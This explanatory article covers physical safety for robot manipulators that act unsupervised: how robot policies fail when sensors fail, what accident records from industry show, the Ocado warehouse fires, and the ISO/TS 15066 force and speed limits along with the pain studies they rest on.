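# Safety of robots that handle objects without human supervision

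## What it means for a robot to act unsupervised, and how it can fail

Robots that handle objects have at least one arm and some kind of hand for grasping, carrying, placing or operating things. The oldest are the fixed arms in car factories. Newer ones ride on wheels (mobile manipulators) or have a roughly human shape (humanoids), and their makers intend them for warehouses, hospitals and homes. In autonomous manipulation, a robot chooses its own movements as it grasps, moves or uses objects, rather than replaying a fixed program or being steered by a person. The safety problem is to keep such a robot from hurting anyone or breaking anything, even when a task goes wrong and nobody is in the room.

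Most robots at work today do not choose their movements. They are single-purpose units that do one job, such as spray-painting cars, over and over (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026, *What “Safe Robot” Means*). The world's stock of industrial robots reached a record 5 million in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). Newer kinds are less common. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres), according to the federation's release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry.

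The same release describes most humanoid applications as specialised and says they "often require human teleoperation", meaning that a person steers the robot from elsewhere. In Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), the federation's secretary general says that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, since research institutions bought them or companies used them to generate training data. The article also cites a Bank of America estimate of 90,000 humanoid shipments for 2026, so the numbers may be changing fast, but in 2025 few humanoids did useful work alone all day.

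### Who is watching

In a laboratory, a researcher often stands next to the robot arm with a hand near the stop button. Even this full supervision has limits. A glass that slides off a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, which leaves a person hardly any time to react. The researcher can prevent problems that build up over seconds, such as the arm drifting towards the wrong object or a pan tilting further and further.

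Other robots run by themselves with a person on call. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a test rig called AutoEval, on which one arm attempted about 850 drawer tasks a day and needed three human interventions in 24 hours, or about one per 280 attempts. The person on call arrives after something has gone wrong, which is good enough for a stuck drawer in a laboratory but not for a hot pan on a tea towel.

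Sometimes nobody is available to help because the household is asleep, or because the network connection has dropped and the robot cannot send an alarm. The robot must then reach a safe state on its own, meaning a condition in which it can remain without causing harm.

A robot operates unsupervised when no person is watching closely enough to step in before harm occurs. This includes a robot with a person on call, however quickly that person answers. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Many of these would be only nuisances if someone were watching, but when the robot is unsupervised, no one steps in to stop them before they can cause harm.

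### One task through the control chain

Suppose someone tells a home robot to clear a table that has a kitchen knife and a hot pan on it. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot turns such a request into motion. Software interprets the sensor data and keeps a record of the surroundings. A planner or a policy (the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings into movements) proposes what to do. A motion controller converts the proposal into motor commands, which move the arm and gripper. The movement changes the scene, and new sensor readings start the loop again.

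Something can go wrong at every step of a robot's operation. A fault is a defect in a part, a program or a model, while a failure is the moment when the robot does not do what it should.

Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, work badly on transparent and shiny surfaces, such as a drinking glass. *Physical AI* cites ClearGrasp, a program that reconstructs the missing depth data for transparent objects and raised a two-finger gripper's success rate on them from 12% to 72%.

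A camera can also keep delivering an old picture. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared this failure with a black camera image in simulation, using π0.5, a widely used robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence. With working cameras, the policy completed 95.3% of tasks. When the wrist camera was black from the start, success fell to 21.3%, and the robot displaced other objects in 5.3% of runs. When the same camera froze on its first image, success fell to zero. The robot displaced other objects in 42.7% of runs, and in 36% it pressed on something with more than 100 newtons, roughly the weight of ten kilograms, for several steps in a row. A frozen picture is worse than none because it still looks like valid input. The robot's commands stayed almost identical to normal ones for about the first second, then drifted in other directions.

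The researchers repeated the test on a real arm, with ten trials per condition. Success fell to zero with the black wrist image as well as with the frozen one. In simulation, freezing the image had consistently moved the arm closer to its joint limits, but this did not happen consistently on the real arm. The percentages show how the failure unfolds, not how often accidents would happen in a kitchen.

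**Policy.** Now let the knife lie across the rim of the pan. The instruction concerns the pan, so the policy grasps the handle and lifts, and the knife slides off. The pan still arrives at the sink. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, call this "unsafe success" and built 97 simulated tasks to measure it, each with a dangerous shortcut and at least one safe way to reach the same goal. In one, a bottle stands on a coffee can that the robot must move to a plate. The policy moves the can, the bottle falls, and an ordinary benchmark records a success. SafeStage therefore splits the success rate in two:

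success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

Harm can also occur after a robot appears to have succeeded, so the simulation runs for five more seconds with the robot held still, in case an orange rolls off its plate or a bottle tips over at the edge of a shelf. Luo and colleagues tested four current policies on these tasks and found that completed tasks often included a safety violation. A high success rate on an ordinary benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a robot can safely handle a knife without supervision.

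**Motion controller.** This link requires no judgement, but the policy and the controller must use the same conventions for position and direction. *Physical AI* gives the example of a hand at 0.10 metres that should move to 0.12. The policy can send "0.12" as a position or "0.02" as a step, as long as the controller interprets the number the same way. If the controller treats 0.12 as a step, the hand moves to 0.22 metres, which is ten centimetres too far, and may hit somebody's cup. If the two programs' axes are rotated 90 degrees from each other, the hand moves sideways instead of forwards.

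When a robot arm's motors lose power, the arm sinks with whatever it is holding unless a brake engages. Cutting the power is therefore not always a safe way to stop the robot. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that an interruption of the power supply not make a machine drop or throw what it holds.

A gripper can fail when a greasy handle slips from its fingers. The robot can detect from the opening between the fingers and the current in the gripper's motor that it is holding something, but not whether the grasp is stable. Suction cups can also lose their grip because they depend on an airtight seal. Dex-Net 3.0, a program that chooses where to place the cup, succeeded on 98% of basic objects and 58% of objects with deliberately awkward shapes.

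A fault in one part of a robot often makes a different part fail. In another of their simulations, Suh and colleagues blacked out the wrist camera after the gripper had closed on the object. A version of π0.5 that also received readings from the robot's joints and gripper dropped the object in 4.0% of runs, compared with 28.7% for a version without those readings. Anyone who saw only the drop would have inspected the gripper rather than the camera.

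A fault can also go almost unnoticed. When the camera overlooking the scene was blacked out, the real arm completed nine tasks out of ten, but in two of those nine it touched something it should have left alone. A robot can also fail when none of its parts are broken. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm stays clear of the pitcher and every collision check passes, but the cord pulls the pitcher over the edge.

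### Hazard, risk and the order of protection

A hazard is a possible source of harm. A knife is a hazard even when it is in a drawer and the robot is switched off and has no faults. The Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability of an injury and its degree. A robot that drops a plastic cup every day poses little risk, while one that drops a knife once in several years may pose a great deal if a toddler often sits under the table where it works. The risk therefore depends on both the robot and the household, and the manufacturer controls only the robot.

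Engineers reduce risk in a fixed order, which the Regulation requires manufacturers to follow. They first remove the hazard if they can, or reduce it by design. They then add guards and protective devices against what remains, and finally inform users about the risk that is left. For the pan, removing the hazard means waiting until it has cooled, and for the knife, it may mean not having the robot handle knives at all. A lidded tray is a guard, and in a broader sense so are limits on the arm's speed and on the force of its contact with people. A spoken "careful, hot" or a line in the manual comes last, because a warning works only if somebody notices, understands and acts on it.

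Unsupervised operation makes that order even stricter, because warnings don't help a sleeping owner or a dog. An emergency stop button is much less useful when nobody is near enough to press it, and the Regulation treats such buttons only as a backup to other measures.

Definitions of harm differ. Tsai and colleagues include harm to people, animals, property and the robot itself. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a hazard is narrower, covering only injury and damage to health. Genorma's *prEN ISO 12100*, a catalogue entry, records that ISO 12100, the general international standard for assessing the risks of machines, excludes damage to domestic animals, property and the environment. This gap is tolerable in a factory, where there are no pets and the robot's owner usually owns the goods it might crush. In a home, scorched tables, flooded floors and scalded pets are among the most likely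 bad outcomes. ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, includes domestic animals and property where relevant. Damage to the robot matters for safety as well as cost, because a cracked gripper may later drop a pan.

### Programmed paths and learned movements

To program an industrial arm, an engineer records a series of positions, which the controller replays repeatedly. The engineer can run the path slowly, measure how far and how fast the arm travels, find the places where it could trap a hand, and put a fence around it. These checks remain valid because the path stays the same.

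*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, requires a risk assessment of the robot under ISO 12100. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer begins such an assessment by determining the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Every later step depends on those limits, since the manufacturer identifies the hazards within them and then estimates, evaluates and reduces the risks.

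Engineers cannot check a robot's movements in advance when a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls it. A VLA, such as π0.5, is a large trained policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) treats RT-2, a system from Google, as the turning point. RT-2 represented movements as tokens, the small units from which a language model composes text, and its developers trained it on web data and robot demonstrations together. A VLA has no stored path. It generates each movement from the current image and instruction, so the movement changes if someone shifts the pan by ten centimetres or phrases the request differently.

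The limits of the machine are hard to define for a robot that accepts any instruction, because its intended use is hard to state. Its hazards are also hard to list. Robotics has traditionally defined safety as staying out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as those in which the arm strikes a person, as *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) explains. An engineer can write down such a set and calculate with it. But a robot that leaves a blanket on a space heater, or hands a whole blueberry to a one-year-old, may never enter a state that anyone thought to forbid. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every rule needed to prevent such actions.

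One program cannot easily guard against both collisions and dangers that depend on context. According to *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), software that checks physical limits cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular context, while models that can interpret the context do not act in real time, so they cannot prevent a collision.

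Engineers can still analyse in advance whatever holds for every movement the policy could produce. The arm's reach, its weight, the maximum output of its motors and the way its brakes engage do not depend on the instruction. The Machinery Regulation relies on this kind of limit when it requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within a "defined task and movement space". The movement space is geometric, and engineers know how to enforce it, but nobody has a comparable method for keeping a robot within a task such as tidying up.

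Because no analysis can foresee every movement, protection must pursue three aims, which are easy to confuse. The first is to avoid faults, for example with better training data or a more reliable camera. The second is to catch faults early. A frozen camera image need not cause harm if a monitor detects within the first second that the picture has stopped changing. The third is to limit the damage once a fault has got through, which Tsai and colleagues make the goal wherever harm can no longer be prevented.

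Improving one aspect of a robot's performance can worsen another. When Suh and colleagues trained policies on blacked-out images, success improved in some conditions, but unintended contact or disturbance of nearby objects increased in others. A robot must also act safely after it detects a fault. For example, if it detects a camera fault while carrying a hot pan to the sink, it still has to put the pan down somewhere that will not burn.

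## What accident records show

Most of the failures described so far happened in simulations and laboratories, but employers, insurers and fire services also write reports about real accidents. These reports mostly involve older industrial robots that repeat fixed programs, but they show what people were doing when a robot hurt them, which matters for any robot that works alone.

### Three American counts

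Researchers who want to count robot accidents in the United States have to search the records for them, because the official injury codes have had no category reserved for robots. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a government census of work-related deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless". Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. A fatal fall during maintenance on a robot would count, but a death would not count just because the person's job description mentioned robots.

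*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the severe injury reports that employers send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. These reports cover non-fatal injuries that lead to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. OSHA estimates that its federal rules apply to only about half of US workers (AIHA, *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024*, 2026).

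The newest and largest count, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), examined insurance claims, including those for minor cuts and bruises. Three reviewers read 2,399 possible cases and kept 1,076.

| Study | Cases | Period | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 41 deaths | 1992–2017 | 34 (83%) | 7 (17%) |
| Sanders and colleagues | 77 severe accidents | 2015–2022 | 54 (70%) | 23 (30%) |
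| Suresh and colleagues | 1,076 claims | 2001–2020 | 937 (87%) | 64 (6%), the rest unclear |

Fixed robots account for most cases in all three counts, but this does not show that they are more dangerous than mobile robots, because none of the studies had data on how many people worked beside each kind. In the OSHA reports, fixed robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet. A mobile manipulator could plausibly cause either kind of injury.

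Most of the Ohio injuries were minor, and 85% of the claims involved no more than seven days off work. But six workers could never work again, and their claims made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost. The robot had no power at the time of the injury in 19% of all claims. People also hurt themselves by straining to lift robot parts or by falling.

The 77 robot accidents come to about ten a year, a small number compared with the 9,034 severe injury reports of all kinds that employers sent OSHA in 2024. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports that South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

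Deaths have continued since the period Layne studied. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a worker crushed by a spot-welding robot in September 2022 and another who died of chest injuries under a robot arm in February 2024. The results also include an employee who died of natural causes, so a keyword search alone cannot produce a reliable count.

### The person who comes to fix it

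Layne found 41 deaths, and in at least 24 of them someone was carrying out maintenance on the robot. The descriptions of 17 of these 24 cases include the type of work, and in 12 of the 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for the cause of a problem. A robot cell, cage or curtain appears in the descriptions of about a quarter of the 41 deaths, but Layne doesn't report how many people had stepped inside one.

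The true share of maintenance deaths may be higher, because many descriptions were short. Maintenance appears in 42% of cases up to 2004 and 73% of later ones, and Layne suggests that better record-keeping may explain the difference. The official code for people caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning applied to only 11 deaths, so a search using that code alone would have missed more than half of the maintenance cases.

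Several investigated deaths happened while workers were on or near machines that still had power. In 1984 the arm of a die-casting robot struck a worker who had entered its cell without shutting off the power. In another case, an injection-moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools. A driverless forklift restarted and crushed a third worker, who was trying to remove debris from it. Nobody had applied a lockout to any of the three machines. A lockout means disconnecting the power and locking the switch so that no one can turn it back on.

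A robot that has stopped may therefore only be paused. If debris in front of a sensor is keeping it stopped, removing the debris can set it moving again, unless the robot needs a separate, deliberate command to restart.

The maintenance share is based on only 41 deaths, but other evidence also links robot accidents to maintenance. Layne notes that OSHA cites findings from Japan and Sweden that many robot injuries happen during maintenance, repair, testing, setup and programming. Suresh and colleagues did not record whether maintenance was under way, but they describe a similar accident in which an employee reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch and a wheel ran over his hand.

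For an unsupervised robot, the person at risk is often the one who arrives after it has stopped. That person did not see what went wrong and may not know whether the robot is broken, blocked or about to continue. A factory can send a trained technician to padlock the power switch in the off position. If a home robot stops with its arm inside the dishwasher, the person who reaches in to free a plate is probably its owner and might be a child.

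Homes may also have accidents that factories have largely prevented. A fence keeps workers away from an industrial arm during normal operation, so when people do get close to it, they are often doing maintenance. A home robot has no fence, so people could be hurt while sharing a kitchen with a working robot as well as while freeing a stuck one.

Lack of supervision can also delay rescue. In 1979 a robot arm at a car plant struck and killed a worker, the first robot-related death in the United States. The robot kept working, and nobody found the worker for 30 minutes.

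### The Ocado fires

Ocado, a British online supermarket, had two fires that began among its warehouse robots, which travel over the top of a storage grid and collect groceries from it. The warehouse at Andover in southern England had two of these grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, and Ocado had not designed them for people to enter.

Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the first fire partly from the company's camera footage. At 01:41 on 5 February 2019, an electric arc formed while a robot was charging. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019) reports that the fault set fire to the robot's plastic lid. The system that sampled the warehouse air for early signs of fire did not work as designed, and the fire burned for about half an hour before an engineer saw it at 02:15.

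Staff then tried to put the fire out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. When they realised it was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service, about an hour after the fire had started.

By then the fire was deep inside a grid full of fuel, where firefighters could not reach it. Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked at the site over four days, and some residents had to leave their homes. The building was a total loss. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's follow-up report, *Presentation* (2019), concluded that no firefighting could have saved it, given how the fire had developed.

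BBC News put the cost of the Ocado warehouse fire at £100 million, while Logistics Matters' *Ocado fire* gives £110 million. The warehouse had processed more than 30,000 orders a week, about a tenth of Ocado's capacity, and the company planned to cut 400 jobs. Insurance covered part of the loss, and Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2022) list £78.6 million of insurance income from the fire in the 2021 financial year.

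Ocado concluded that the plastic lids on its robots served no practical purpose and removed them at its other sites, which left less fuel for a fire. The company also added smoke detectors near the equipment and planned more heat sensors. It said no other warehouse used the same first-generation chargers.

The second fire started on 16 July 2021 at Erith in London, after three robots collided on the grid. About 800 staff had left the building before fire crews arrived, according to The Grocer. Bateman (2021) reports in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* that the London Fire Brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters.

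A collision caused a fire at Ocado's Erith fulfilment centre, but the building survived. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) reports no injuries and damage to less than 1% of the grid. The site was operating again two days later, although reduced capacity there held back orders in the second half of the year. The company did not explain how the collision had caused the fire.

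Ocado credits the containment of the Erith fire partly to measures it introduced after Andover. That is plausible, but the circumstances also differed. The Erith fire broke out on a Friday afternoon with hundreds of people on site, whereas the Andover fire started in the middle of the night and nobody noticed it for half an hour. The people who responded at Andover also made things worse by turning off the sprinklers. Having someone on call is a weak safeguard if that person does not know which automatic protections to leave alone.

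### The lawsuit against Figure AI

On 21 November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid developer Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him that September, days after he made his most direct safety complaints. He says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025).

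The complaint refers to impact tests on the company's Figure 02 robot. It alleges that the robot could exert forces far above those needed to fracture an adult's skull, according to a summary by the law firm DDG. It also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, The Rundown Robotics reports. Gruendel alleges that the company gutted a safety plan after he presented it to investors, according to Futurism.

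Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* reports that Figure AI denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. Gruendel's claims are one side of an employment dispute. Even if the test results are accurate, they show how much harm a collision could do but not how likely one is.

The refrigerator incident, if it happened as alleged, also shows how easily a warning sign can go unrecorded in accident statistics. A damaged door doesn't lead to an injury claim or a severe injury report. Outsiders learned of the incident because a former employee went to court.

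### What the records leave out

The counts depend heavily on what researchers call a robot. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* cites an earlier count by NIOSH researchers of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne believes the later search also missed cases, since it could find only those whose descriptions contained the search terms.

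The Ohio claims also exclude the self-employed and most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Some injured workers never file a claim, for example because they fear retaliation.

None of the three American studies counts the hours that robots worked or that people spent near them, so their data cannot show an accident rate or how reliable a robot is. Deaths in Layne's data stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. In Ohio, claims fell by 51% over 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. Both trends are encouraging, but the fall in claims could also mean that fewer people worked near robots.

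All three datasets cover only workers. The census counts deaths at work, the OSHA reports come from employers, and the Ohio claims come from insured workers. A cleaner injured by a client's robot might appear in them, but a member of the client's family injured by the same robot would not. A lack of home accidents in these records is therefore not evidence that home robots are safe.

The data contain little about robots that choose their own movements. Layne's cases appear to involve mostly traditional industrial robots, and the Ohio reviewers classed only 34 of 1,076 claims, or 3.2%, as involving autonomous or automatic machines. Some of those machines were vehicles that follow set routes. All three datasets end before 2023, when Google introduced RT-2.

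Future records could be more useful if they identified the machine. Suresh and colleagues propose that injury reports include the robot's model number. For a robot with a learned policy, investigators would also need the software version, because an update can change how the robot moves without changing its model number.

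## Limiting the force of a collision with a person

The maker of a home robot has to assume that the arm will sometimes hit someone. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows such contact but keeps its force, pressure and energy below set limits. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) instead slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. Both can work for a robot that chooses its own movements, because an engineer can cap the arm's speed without knowing where it will move next.

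The usual limits for power and force limiting (PFL) come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. A 2025 standard for factory robots includes the same limits, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli note in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026).

### From a force limit to a speed limit

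When a robot hits a person, the flesh compresses, and the force rises as it compresses further. ISO/TS 15066 models this as a collision between two masses with a spring between them. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact, not the mass of the whole arm. The body part has an effective mass m_H, and the flesh has a stiffness k. The specification sets a maximum force F_max for each part of the body, and Zanella and colleagues show step by step how a speed limit follows from F_max.

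Suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the person is standing still. The flesh compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, which is the moment of greatest force. Momentum stays constant, so this common speed is m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it. The difference is ½μv², where μ is called the reduced mass:

μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

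The missing energy has gone into the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its maximum, gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Whether the robot then bounces off makes no difference, because the force has already peaked.

For the chest, the specification gives a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms, according to the table in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). The 140-newton limit applies to quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part or keeps pressing on it. The limit doubles to 280 newtons for transient contact, a brief impact after which the body part can recoil. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms,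 μ is 10 × 40/50 = 8 kilograms, and the speed limit is 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second.

If the person is standing with their back against a wall, the chest cannot recoil, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy mass and μ rises to the robot's full 10 kilograms. All of the robot's kinetic energy goes into the flesh. The force limit also returns to 140 newtons, which lowers the maximum speed to 140/√(10 × 25,000), or 0.28 metres per second. The halved force limit causes most of this reduction. The loss of recoil alone would have lowered the speed by only about a tenth.

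For a hand, recoil matters far more, because a free hand is light and moves out of the way. The same formulas give these limits for a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms:

| Body part | Force limit, clamped (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit, free (m/s) | Speed limit, clamped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Thigh | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
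| Hand | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The face has the lowest limits partly because its force limit does not double for a brief impact. The thigh's effective mass is 75 kilograms, the mass of a whole person, because someone standing on a leg cannot pull it back.

A robot that cannot tell which body part it might hit, or whether that part could get trapped, has to keep to the lowest speed limit for any possible collision. Zanella and colleagues calculated that this limit is about 0.10 metres per second for the Franka Emika Panda, a light arm common in research laboratories, so its hand would take six seconds to cross 60 centimetres of worktop. With reliable information about the person, the same arm could often move more than ten times as fast.

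According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of the 2025 factory standard also has a simpler rule, which treats any contact as safe if the robot is moving at less than 0.25 metres per second. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, this speed is above the formula's limit for a clamped hand and about three times the limit for a clamped face.

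### Whose pain the limits reflect

ISO/TS 15066 uses the onset of pain as its threshold because pain begins well before injury. Zanella and colleagues trace its limits largely to a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body until it began to hurt. That study tested only slow, sustained pressing. The limits for brief impacts are twice as high, based on other evidence that tissue tolerates a short load better.

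The evidence for some of these limits is weak. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, explain that only the pressure limits for clamping come from the Mainz measurements. The force limits for blunt contact are estimates from older literature, and the specification treats them as preliminary.

Behrens and colleagues sought to replace the specification's limits with ones based on measurements of 112 people of working age. For clamping, they used a device that pressed harder and harder until the volunteer felt slight pain and released it with a switch. For impacts, they swung a pendulum at the volunteer a little faster each time. German accident insurers commissioned and funded the tests, which the research institute Fraunhofer IFF ran (Fraunhofer IFF, 2021). The new limits for the breastbone were 80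 newtons for clamping and 110 newtons for an impact, compared with the specification's 140 and 280. In the chest example, the new limits would reduce the speed limit from 0.63 to 0.25 metres per second for a free chest, and from 0.28 to 0.16 for a clamped one.

Behrens and colleagues set these lower limits at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, the same percentile that the specification uses for its clamping pressures. Three quarters of the thresholds lie below such a limit, so even a contact exactly at the lower limit would hurt about three people in four, at least slightly.

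Three Korean studies point in a similar direction, though their volunteers were all men and mostly young. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, clamped 40 men in their twenties at the 29 sites and recorded the force at which they first felt pain and the most force they could bear. At the breastbone, the 75th percentiles were 50 and 246 newtons, and the specification's limit of 140 newtons falls between them. The same was true at nearly every site. Some volunteers had red or bruised skin afterwards, but none needed treatment.

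The measured pain threshold for an impact depends heavily on the test. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, struck 37 young men on the upper arm and thigh without strapping them in place. On the upper arm, the 75th percentile of the pain threshold was 272 newtons with a rounded cylinder and 168 with a narrow wedge. Behrens and colleagues, who strapped the body part down and used a smaller contact surface, found 115 newtons for the same muscle. The specification allows 300. All three measured values are below that limit, but they differ too much for a single number to describe a painful blow to the arm.

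Behrens and colleagues also doubt some of the Mainz pressure values. They repeated the clamping test on a control group of 11 people with a probe of the same design, and the Mainz thresholds were on average nearly three times as high. For the abdomen, Mainz reported 335 newtons per square centimetre, while the control group's threshold was 49. Eleven people are a small sample, but Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 men at 15 sites on the body in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, and their values were much closer to the control group's than to Mainz's.

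These disagreements concern pain, which begins at a lower load than injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the load that first causes pain. None of their own volunteers had even slight skin damage. A contact somewhat above the limits would therefore probably leave a healthy adult sore rather than injured.

That reassurance applies only to people like those who took part, and none of these studies tested children. Behrens and colleagues accepted people aged 16 to 67 and excluded those whose health problems could have caused complications. They also left out the neck muscle at their doctors' request, because an impact there could have damaged important nerves. The oldest Korean volunteers were 50. In a home, the person beside the robot may be a toddler whose face is level with the table the robot is clearing, or an old person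 with thin skin and brittle bones. Nobody has shown that the margin between pain and injury is as wide for either of them.

### Mass, edges and recoil

The speed limit also depends on the robot's effective mass, and the specification's method for estimating it is crude. It takes half the mass of all moving parts and adds the load. The UR10e, a common factory arm with about 30 kilograms of moving parts, thus counts as 15 kilograms whatever its posture. In reality, an arm stretched out straight is much harder to push back along its length than sideways. A more exact calculation takes the posture and the direction of impact into account:

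m = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of the impact, M describes how hard the joints are to accelerate, and J converts the speeds of the joints into the speed of the point that hits the person. Zanella and colleagues found that, for the Panda, the half-mass rule limited the speed for a free chest to 57% of the average that the exact method allowed. The rule is usually too cautious, but in some postures it underestimates the effective mass, and the arm may then move too fast. The exact method needs good data about the arm, which can be hard to get. When Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues compared four commercial robots in *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), they found reliable manufacturer data on joint masses for only one.

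Kirschner and colleagues also found that the specification defines its two kinds of contact inconsistently. For example, an arm might strike a hand lying flat on a table, sense the contact and pull back within half a second. This contact is quasi-static by one definition because the hand could not recoil, but it looks transient by another because it was short. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms, an assessor who treats the hand as free would allow a speed of 1.36 metres per second, while one who treats it as clamped would allow 0.16.

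The limits apply only to blunt surfaces and are far too high for sharp edges. The same force does more damage when it acts on a smaller area, so the pressure limit determines the acceptable force for small areas. According to DGUV (2019), the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, the permitted force rises in proportion to the contact area until it reaches the force limit, then stays constant for larger areas.

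Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, tested what edges and points do to a body part that is free to recoil. They attached pig feet, as substitutes for human hands, to one pendulum and struck them with another that had the effective mass of a light robot arm, between 3 and 9 kilograms. Of 720 impacts at up to 2 metres per second, 333 cut the skin and another 19 damaged tendon or bone.

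The most harmful of the three metal shapes was a pointed corner. In impacts at up to 1 metre per second, it cut the skin in 25% of cases when the struck pendulum had an effective mass of 2.6 kilograms and in 32% when it had 6.4 kilograms. The formula for blunt contact would have allowed a 10-kilogram robot to move at 1.36 metres per second where it could hit a free hand. At up to 0.5 metres per second, the corner still cut the skin in 17% of impacts on the heavier pendulum, but the other two shapes did not cut it. The tests were exploratory and used pig skin, which differs from human skin, so the results give reason for caution about points and edges but do not establish limits.

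However, the limits can be stricter than necessary for blunt contact with a free body part. In the pig tests, injuring a foot that could recoil took more than twice the mass and speed that had injured fixed feet in the group's earlier tests. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, measured 2,250 collisions between three robots and a force-measuring device. In some set-ups, a robot could move at up to four times the speed the formula prescribed and still keep the force below the limit. They conclude that engineers need to measure collisions for each installation. A factory can do this for a few fixed movements, but a home robot with a learned policy may touch a person in any posture, with any part of its arm.

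### Keeping a distance instead

PFL usually assumes that contact is possible at any moment, so it slows the robot even when the nearest person is in the garden. Avoiding that loss is one aim of the SARA shield, a program that overrides unsafe movements. SSM avoids it by measuring how far away people are. The robot may move quickly as long as the distance to the nearest person is greater than a protective distance S, which ISO/TS 15066 defines as a sum:

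S = v_H (T_R + T_S) + v_R T_R + B + C + Z_H + Z_R

In this formula, v_H is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_R is the robot's speed towards the person. T_R is the time the system takes to react, and T_S is the time the robot then takes to stop. The specification sets v_H at a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second unless the system measures the person's speed.

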